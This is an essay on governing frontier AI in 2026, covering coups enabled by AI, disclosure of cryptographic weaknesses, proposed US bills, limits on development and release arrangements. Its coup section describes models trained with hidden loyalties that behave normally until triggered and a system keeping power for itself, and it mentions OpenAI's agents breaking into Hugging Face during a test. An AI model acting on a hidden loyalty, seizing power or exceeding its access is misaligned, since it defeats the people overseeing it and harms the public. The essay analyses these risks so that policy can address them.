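Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic replied that the bill contained proposals it had publicly supported since June. The payment rule is still a weakness. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to assess their investments. An agency's fee didn't formally depend on a good rating, but a strict agency could easily lose its next customer.

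### How a small group could use AI to seize power

Very capable AI could also give its controllers political power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how in their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*. Davidson, who works at the research institute Forethought, discusses it at length in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

People who want to seize a country illegally have always needed help from soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom can refuse or warn others. A society loses much of that protection if AI can replace most of these helpers. Suppose each helper independently has a 1% chance of exposing the plot. If the plotters need 1,000 helpers, the chance that nobody exposes it is about 0.004%. If AI does most of the work and they need only 20, the chance is about 82%. These numbers are only an illustration, because real helpers influence each other.

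Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make such a coup easier:

- **Loyalty to one person.** A president or chief executive could replace staff with AI systems that follow their orders, including illegal ones.
- **Secret loyalty.** Somebody with access to training could make a model that behaves normally until it has a chance to help them. If the armed forces then used the model, its hidden loyalty would go with it. The model might also pass the loyalty on when it helped to train its successors.
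- **Exclusive access.** A few people could have the only AI that is very good at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. They could use many thousands of copies before anyone outside knew what the system could do.

Company leaders are best placed to give AI systems secret loyalties because they control training. A head of state is better placed to demand open loyalty from these systems, and already commands an army. This is therefore an argument against unchecked control by any small group, whether it runs a company or a country. Davidson and colleagues advise governments not to merge AI development into one central project unless doing so is necessary to reduce other risks.

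The most obvious objection is that the plotters would need AI that reliably obeyed them. The break-ins of 2026 show that developers can't yet guarantee this. Most companies also train their models to refuse serious crimes. But copies of one model, unlike soldiers, tend to behave alike, so ten thousand of them will probably all refuse or all obey, depending on their training.

Competition is another check on company leaders who might use AI to seize power, because they lack exclusive access if their rivals have similar AI. This check weakens as a company's lead grows, and the public can't measure that lead in unreleased models. Armies also rely mostly on human soldiers for now, so a company's leaders would find it very hard to hold a country by force.

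A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about the report, argues that a human coup could lead to a takeover by AI itself, though some people regard the two as alternatives because a country can have only one ruler. The commenter's reasoning is that the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power and couldn't easily use other people to supervise it, so a system with its own goals could keep the power for itself. If the commenter is right, a failure of alignment changes who ends up in charge but doesn't remove the danger of an attempted coup.

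Davidson and colleagues recommend testing AI systems for hidden loyalties, prohibiting them from helping with coups, and giving several independent groups access to the most powerful capabilities. Releasing the weights would also end exclusive access, but would give the same capabilities to anyone who wanted to misuse them.

### Who should decide about the cryptography findings?

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Only the companies had known about these dangerous weaknesses until they told the US government, and officials had referred to the discoveries in a public warning on 2 December.

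VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies and the government had been talking since summer. The companies hadn't broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work, and the administration asked the companies to pause it. VandeHei could not establish whether they all did. According to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, disputed reports that it had asked for a pause.

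The companies' statement doesn't mention a pause. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security and decided not to publish their methods. They also strengthened the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. Both plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics, in the first half of 2027.

In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published two attacks that its Claude Mythos Preview model helped find. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). It makes sense to publish an attack on a system nobody relies on and withhold one that could expose people's bank accounts, but in both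 cases the developer made the choice.

Government officials didn't give the public a clear picture either. On 2 December three federal bodies said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA, in a notice, called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two statements. Nobody has named the affected algorithms, so a bank can't tell whether it is exposed and can only follow the general advice to switch.

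Neither the companies nor the NSA should decide such a case alone. The companies understand the findings best, but they don't know every hospital and power station that would need time to prepare, and they have products to sell. The NSA has the expertise but also a conflict of interest, because it can use weaknesses to spy. It kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years. In 2017 hackers published the NSA's tool for exploiting it, and other attackers used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

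In the US government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process, several agencies weigh whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for intelligence work. A similar body could decide when to disclose an AI company's discoveries, provided that it included independent cryptographers and agencies responsible for defence. It should also set a deadline, because somebody else may find the same weakness. If the chance of that is 5% each month, it is 46% over a year. Anthropic and OpenAI found theirs separately, so further discoveries seem likely.

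This is also why a long pause in the research would be unwise. The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Open models make the problem more urgent, because they could probably repeat the work some months after the release of the closed models that first did it.

### Three bills to regulate private laboratories

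According to VandeHei, the NSA already reviews unreleased models, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several. A secret review can stop a reckless company, but outsiders can't tell whether officials apply the same standard to political allies and enemies. A law could set a public standard and let companies challenge decisions in court.

By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals. None was law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. They differ as follows:

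| | Who tests the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability for unintended actions that harm others |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

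Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, argues that "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Her bill best fits the evidence from 2026 because it covers models that companies use internally. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a licence that applied only at release would have come too late. A government evaluator inside OpenAI might have questioned the suspicious activity that staff noticed in June.

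The bill would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. By then, closed models could handle tasks almost ten times as long, at the rate Mozilla estimated. The bill would also give one member of the president's cabinet a great deal of power. That is much safer than letting the same person own the models, but the courts and Congress would still need to watch how the Secretary used that power.

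The cryptography findings show why the legal threshold for government action matters. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government act only against an imminent risk. Anthropic and OpenAI said the cryptographic weaknesses were not an immediate threat, so the bill probably wouldn't have allowed the government to block the models that found them.

### The companies' own limits

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. The same day, Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development.

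OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. It is the exponential of the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A model that typically gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's scores and offered to collaborate, but he had serious doubts about the measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argues that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is strong because a company that had reached the limit could keep training its model through practice and rewards, which can make the model much better at hacking or research without improving its ability to predict text.

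Constantin points out that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check that companies obeyed, or what would happen to those that didn't. For now it is an invitation to negotiate, though it does recognise the danger of racing.

Competition law makes it risky for AI companies to negotiate a slowdown. American law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay better products could count as such an agreement. According to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September 2026, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait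 for one.

A good safety reason may not protect an agreement between companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that it was for Congress to decide whether competition was bad for an industry. Companies can still cooperate in some ways, such as by sharing test methods or information about attacks, and each can slow its development on its own. Most of the antitrust experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

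Legislation would be better than a waiver. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require companies to keep within limits on how fast capabilities grow, so they wouldn't need to make a private deal. This would also address the legitimate worry behind the antitrust objection, that the leading companies could use safety as an excuse to keep prices high and newcomers out.

### Public laboratories and nationalisation

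Governments could also build advanced AI together. People who propose this often use CERN as a model. Each CERN member state has a vote on its council, and richer members pay more. An AI laboratory that spent $100 billion a year would cost the G7 countries about 0.2% of their combined annual output of about $50 trillion. That is a lot for a research project, but they could afford it if they considered the alternative dangerous enough.

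Governments would find it harder to agree on an international laboratory than to fund one. The United States has the leading companies and would give up an advantage by sharing the work. A laboratory without China would also have a powerful rival. In 1946 the United States proposed international ownership of dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union didn't trust the terms and the plan failed.

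CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results. An AI laboratory that copied this rule would share the benefits of its research widely, but it would also have to publish dangerous discoveries. If it kept some results secret, its member governments would need to agree on which ones, and each would have the interests of its own intelligence agencies and companies to consider.

A single government could act faster by nationalising its leading laboratories. After the Second World War, Congress gave a civilian commission ownership of America's nuclear materials and the plants that made them, though private contractors ran many of the plants. A nationalised AI project could likewise keep the companies' engineers and remove the pressure to earn a profit. It could also stop laboratories in one country from racing each other, but it might well worsen the race between countries.

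The greatest disadvantage of government control is that it concentrates power. A president would control both the armed forces and the most capable AI, and secrecy would make it hard for others to know how they used the AI. Under regulation, one organisation builds the AI and another supervises it, so a plot or a serious mistake would have to get past both.

| | Who decides | Who pays | Who can stop a project |
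|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated private laboratories | Companies, within rules set by a regulator | Investors and customers | The company, the regulator or a court |
| International laboratory | Member governments | Taxpayers in the member countries | The governing council, or large contributors who withdraw their money |
| Nationalised laboratory | One government | That country's taxpayers | The government, or a legislature that cuts the budget |
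| Wide release | Anyone with a copy and enough computing power | Whoever trained the model | The developer before release, but nobody afterwards |

### If the best AI were cheap

The argument that only investors can afford AI research hardly applies to the Thousand Brains Project, which trains Monty with very little computation. Astera's donor can also pay for large neuroscience experiments. If a short learning algorithm turned out to be enough for general AI, a charity, a university or a company such as Flourish could develop it, and the cost of research would not justify private ownership.

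Such an algorithm would also escape most of the controls on language models. Chip rules would matter less if it ran on ordinary computers. Perplexity wouldn't measure it, because a system that learns by moving and sensing doesn't predict text. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 concentrated on the largest developers and most advanced models. That focus is reasonable while dangerous AI costs billions of dollars to build, but a small laboratory with a powerful algorithm could fall outside the rules until it had published or sold its discovery.

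Exclusive access to advanced AI could be more dangerous if it needs only a short program, because a few people can keep a program secret more easily than a huge data centre. Regulators would therefore need to base their rules on what a system can do, and require developers of any size to report a major advance before releasing it. Monty is nowhere near such an advance, and applying these rules to today's brain-inspired research would burden small teams for almost no gain in safety.

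## What lies between fully open and fully closed?

A small laboratory with a powerful discovery can choose an arrangement between publishing everything and hiding everything. Developers have tried several, but many depend on a trained model that the developer can keep on its own computers. A group whose discovery is a short learning algorithm has fewer options, and it loses most of them when it publishes a paper.

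### Letting some people in first

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group, watches what happens and then widens access. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, only to selected partners, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic later gave access to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries.

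The partners had about seven months at most, because in November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as advance notice of when an ability will become available without the developer's protections. A staged release therefore helps only to the extent that defenders finish repairs in that time.

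Governments can also ask for a staged release. In June 2026, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners approved by the US government, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*. An executive order that month had set up a voluntary system for vetting the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. OpenAI agreed to the limited preview but objected to this kind of process becoming the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who want to use them.

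Under supervised access, a developer controls who uses a model and how, without promising that everyone will eventually get it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. The public gets Fable, whose safeguards block or limit risky work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos, and by default Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days to check for misuse. The safeguards seem to hinder most scientists only slightly, though they probably affect virologists more. On a general test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%.

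The main weakness of supervised access is that somebody can take it away. In June 2026 Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, days after releasing them, to comply with a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Fable was still unavailable two weeks later, according to *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (O'Brien, 2026). Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, said almost nobody in his industry believed the action had a factual basis. Researchers with downloaded weights could have kept working. The developer also chooses who gets access, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to show that its model is unsafe.

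### Delaying or withholding publication

Companies can delay the release of ideas as well as models. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), Google DeepMind holds back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often have to persuade several colleagues that a paper is worth publishing. One researcher couldn't imagine the company publishing the transformer paper now.

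A delay can easily become permanent for reasons unrelated to safety. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind blocked some papers, including comparisons that made its Gemini models look bad. By November 2026, some of DeepMind's London staff were complaining that confidentiality rules kept them from telling the public the truth about AI (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*). If the people who review papers for danger also protect the company's products, outsiders can't tell whether they held a paper back for safety or to protect the products.

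Reviewers can also act too late. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked two teams to leave out details of how they had made a bird flu virus spread between ferrets. One team had already described its work at a conference. The board changed its mind the next year, and both papers appeared with their methods.

Google tried an unusual compromise between openness and secrecy in March 2026. Its researcher Craig Gidney had found a way to cut, by a factor of about ten, the resources a future quantum computer would need to attack elliptic curve cryptography, which protects cryptocurrencies among other things. Defenders needed to know the new estimate, but publishing the method might have helped attackers. Google therefore published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets readers verify that someone has a solution without seeing it. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing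 quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* presents this as a way to support the estimates without revealing the details of the attack.

The secret lasted about two months. André Schrottenloher, a researcher in Rennes, read the team's earlier papers, worked out the key ideas and published a design with similar costs. One of those papers had already explained how to do the most expensive step, a multiplication, in less space. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, wouldn't have expected the secret to last even without those papers:

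- Announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem.
- Knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find, because nobody has to wonder whether they are wasting their time.
- The announcement tells criminals and spies whom to threaten.

Gidney now thinks his team should simply have published. His experience is one case, in a tiny field where the team had already published the main idea. But a brain-inspired project that has published for years would be in much the same position.

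When Anthropic and OpenAI announced their cryptographic discoveries in December, they gave imitators less to work with by withholding the methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They did say that the weaknesses don't affect the US government's new post-quantum standards, so defenders know which replacements to use. But other researchers now know there is something to find, and some will presumably look for it.

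### Publishing only the safety work

A developer can publish its safety work and keep secret what makes the system capable, as Bostrom recommends where the two can be separated. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company published a 244-page account of the model's abilities, its first for a model it wasn't selling. Outsiders could read about the model's dangers without having access to the model itself.

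It is often hard to tell which work counts as safety work. Nielsen points out that when Bostrom introduced the idea of speeding up protective technologies in 2002, he listed superintelligence among them because it could help against dangerous nanotechnology. Few people would put it on that list today. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who plans to release a disease and vaccinate only their own side. AI researchers developed training on people's ratings partly to make systems safer, but it also turned language models into products companies could sell.

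Brain-inspired projects face the same difficulty. Byrnes would publish work on innate drives and withhold learning rules, but a paper on how a drive steers learning might have to describe both the drive and the learning rule.

### Licences with conditions

Some developers let anyone download a model but restrict what people do with it. BigScience released BLOOM under a licence that forbids, among other things, using it to give medical advice or to spread falsehoods in order to harm others. Anyone who passes on the model must also pass on the restrictions. The licence gives a careful company a reason to avoid the forbidden uses but, like Kimi K3's, it won't stop criminals.

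Copyleft licences allow any use but require people to share source code, and some require more than others:

| Licence | When users must share source code |
|---|---|
| GNU General Public License (GPL) | When they distribute the program or a modified version |
| Lesser GPL (LGPL) | The same for the licensed library, but a closed program may use it |
| Affero GPL (AGPL) | Also when they let people use a modified version over a network |

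If Monty had an AGPL licence instead of its MIT licence, a company that ran an improved version as an online service would have to offer its users the code.

AI makes copyleft much easier to avoid. In March 2026 Dan Blanchard, who maintains a Python library called chardet, used a coding agent to rewrite it in about five working days. He released the new version under an MIT licence instead of the LGPL. An analysis found that less than 1.3% of the new version's structure overlapped with earlier versions. The original author, Mark Pilgrim, objected that Blanchard had worked on the old code for a decade and couldn't claim to have started afresh, and no court has ruled on the dispute.

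Hatta (2026) argues in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that copyleft always depended on rewriting software being more work than obeying its licence. Rewriting a large system such as the Linux kernel would still be very hard, but small libraries are already easy to replace. A short learning algorithm would be among the easiest programs to rewrite, so copyleft would protect it least.

### Rebuilding a system to check it

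Masayuki Hatta proposes a different obligation for developers of general AI, who would have to publish enough for other people to rebuild a system and confirm that it is the one described. He had suggested this briefly in *Several Issues Regarding Data Governance in AGI* (2025). By general AI he means systems that can improve or copy themselves, which is narrower than the usual definition.

Programmers already do this with ordinary software. A "build" turns source code into the file that a computer runs. The build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same code and tools gets an identical file. A mismatch can reveal that somebody tampered with the file after it left the programmers.

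For an AI system, the developer would have to publish:

- the exact training data, and the code that prepared it;
- the training code and settings, with the starting weights or the random seed that generates them;
- the state of the training process at each checkpoint;
- the exact versions of the software tools, and the hardware.

Another group would repeat the training and calculate a hash of the result, a short code that changes if even one bit of the weights differs. If the hash matched the developer's, the published ingredients did produce the published model. Few users could do this, so Hatta wants independent bodies to do it for them. A system that rewrites itself would also need a signed log of every change it made to its code and every dataset it created.

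Hatta's test has a stricter data requirement than the Open Source AI Definition, which accepts a detailed description when the developer can't share the data. Training on similar data would produce a similar model but not identical weights. A model trained on private medical records could therefore meet the definition and still fail the test.

Getting identical weights is difficult because computers round numbers. In a common number format, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding. Subtracting 100 million from itself and then adding 1 gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums among many circuits, so the order of addition can vary. This can slightly change the answer, and training can magnify the difference.

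Engineers have made progress on reproducing models' results exactly. In 2025 Thinking Machines Lab got identical answers from a small language model 1,000 times by fixing the order of its calculations, at an overhead of about 61.5%. The team behind SGLang, a program for running models, cut the overhead to about 34% and helped make a form of reinforcement learning fully reproducible. Researchers had earlier reproduced seven smaller models exactly by retraining them.

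Hatta acknowledges that several obstacles remain. Hardly anyone could afford to retrain a trillion-parameter model just to check it. Different types of processor generally can't produce identical results. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a system that rewrites its own training code will remain reproducible, so Hatta treats this as a research goal.

He suggests starting with small models and letting checkers rebuild only samples of a large model's training. Sampling would be more likely to catch widespread cheating than to catch a single hidden change. If a developer divides its training into 100 segments and checkers rebuild 10 at random, they have a 90% chance of finding a problem that affects 20 segments, but only a 10% chance of finding one that affects a single segment.

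A successful rebuild would show where a model came from, but not that it was safe. Someone could hide poisoned examples in the published data, and the rebuilt model would learn from them too. The proposal also lacks copyleft's legal force unless a government or customer requires it. Hatta would start with public purchasing, defence and safety-critical medicine.

The greater problem is that his proposal makes a dangerous system easy to copy. A developer could instead give the ingredients to a trusted checker, who would publish only whether the hashes matched. Outsiders would then have to trust the checker, but the recipe would stay private.

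Monty is a good candidate for reproducible builds because it needs little computing power to train. A version that learned by moving a robot around a house would be harder to rebuild, since the house would never be the same twice. The project would have to publish all the recorded sensor data, and the people living there might object.

### Options without a trained model

These arrangements protect a trained model much better than they protect an algorithm:

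| Arrangement | For a trained model | For a learning algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Works until an open model catches up | Each recipient can pass on the idea |
| Supervised access | The developer can monitor users and cut them off | Works only if users see the results but not the method |
| Restrictive or copyleft licence | Binds people who obey the law | Covers the code, but not a truly independent rewrite |
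| Delay | Works until someone leaks or copies the model | Works until someone leaks or rediscovers the idea |
| Review before publication | Works if it comes before release | Works if it comes before any public discussion |
| Selective sharing | Works if recipients keep the model secure | Works while few people know |
| Publishing only safety work | Works if it doesn't help people build the model | Works if it doesn't reveal the algorithm |

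Delay, review and selective sharing can protect only later discoveries once a brain-inspired project has published a clear paper about its algorithm. The project can still withhold its code, its best settings and any trained copies. Withholding these would slow imitators, as Krakovna argued, but probably by less than in 2016, because AI can now write much of the code. The chardet rewrite doesn't prove this, since Blanchard already knew the original program well.

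### A hypothetical discovery

A hypothetical charity with eight employees develops brain-inspired software in a public repository under an MIT licence. Like the Thousand Brains Project, it asks people to propose fundamental changes publicly before making them. Three months ago, one of its researchers posted an idea for a new learning rule, and two outsiders commented on it. The researcher has now found settings that make the rule match a large language model at a thousandth of the computing cost. If the computing to train the large model cost $100 million, the charity's version would cost $100,000, which thousands of organisations could afford.

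**The first few days.** The result is probably a mistake, as most results like this are. A colleague repeats the experiment from scratch on a separate computer. They keep the new code and settings out of the public repository and switch off any tools that publish test results automatically. Only the two researchers and the executive director know about the result.

The software the rule runs on, the tests and the proposal itself are already public in the repository. The MIT licence has no clause that lets the charity take back permission, and people already have copies. Making the repository private would not remove those copies, and it would alert people that something had happened. But the licence doesn't oblige the charity to publish anything new. It can withhold the settings and the trained system. Most importantly, it can withhold the fact that the rule works, so that to everyone else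 the proposal remains one untested idea among many.

In the second week, the result holds up, so the director tells the board, which needs to know to make an informed decision. Any board member who also works for an AI company should take no part in the decision. The charity's lawyer checks whether any grant requires prompt publication. The lawyer also explains that a patent would let the charity set terms for law-abiding companies, but the patent office would normally publish the method after 18 months. In Europe, the charity's own proposal may already have ruled out a patent.

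In the third week, the charity asks two outside researchers to repeat the work under a confidentiality agreement. It also contacts a government testing body, such as CAISI or AISI. Anthropic and OpenAI did something similar with their cryptographic findings, although a charity with eight employees would have far less influence over what the government did next. The charity shouldn't tell a large AI company, which could use the rule at once and gain an enormous lead.

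Each extra person who knows a secret makes a leak more likely. If each person has an independent 2% chance of leaking it in any month, a plan known to four people has a 62% chance of staying secret for six months, and a plan known to twelve has a 23% chance.

In the fourth week, the board has to decide what to do. It could publish, wait while the testers look for dangers, or offer the trained system as a supervised service. Boasting about the result in a press release while hiding the method would be the worst choice. Gidney's experience suggests that experts would search the charity's public work for clues, where they would find the proposal. If the board isn't ready to publish the rule, it should say nothing about the rule.

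A rule agreed a year earlier would have given the board more options. It might have looked like this:

1. Staff test new learning rules privately, on a small scale, before they post a proposal.
2. If a rule matches a published model with less than a tenth of the computing, it stays private and the director tells the board within two days.
3. Two outside researchers, who have already signed confidentiality agreements, try to repeat the result within three weeks.
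4. The board decides within 60 days. The charity publishes unless the board and the outside researchers agree to extend the delay, and it keeps a written record of their reasons to release later.

The first step would have made the most difference, because the idea would never have been public. The deadline would make it harder for a delay to become permanent, as some delays did at DeepMind. The charity could also have written an exception into its grant agreements. Employees who joined because they believed in openness would have known about the rule from the start.

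The rule's drawback is that outsiders could no longer help with new learning rules at the earliest stage, when their criticism might be most useful. The charity could limit the harm by keeping everything else open, including its sensors, simulations and bug fixes. But anyone may still copy the public code and try out their own learning rules, and if an outsider makes the discovery first, the charity may hear about it only when everyone else does.
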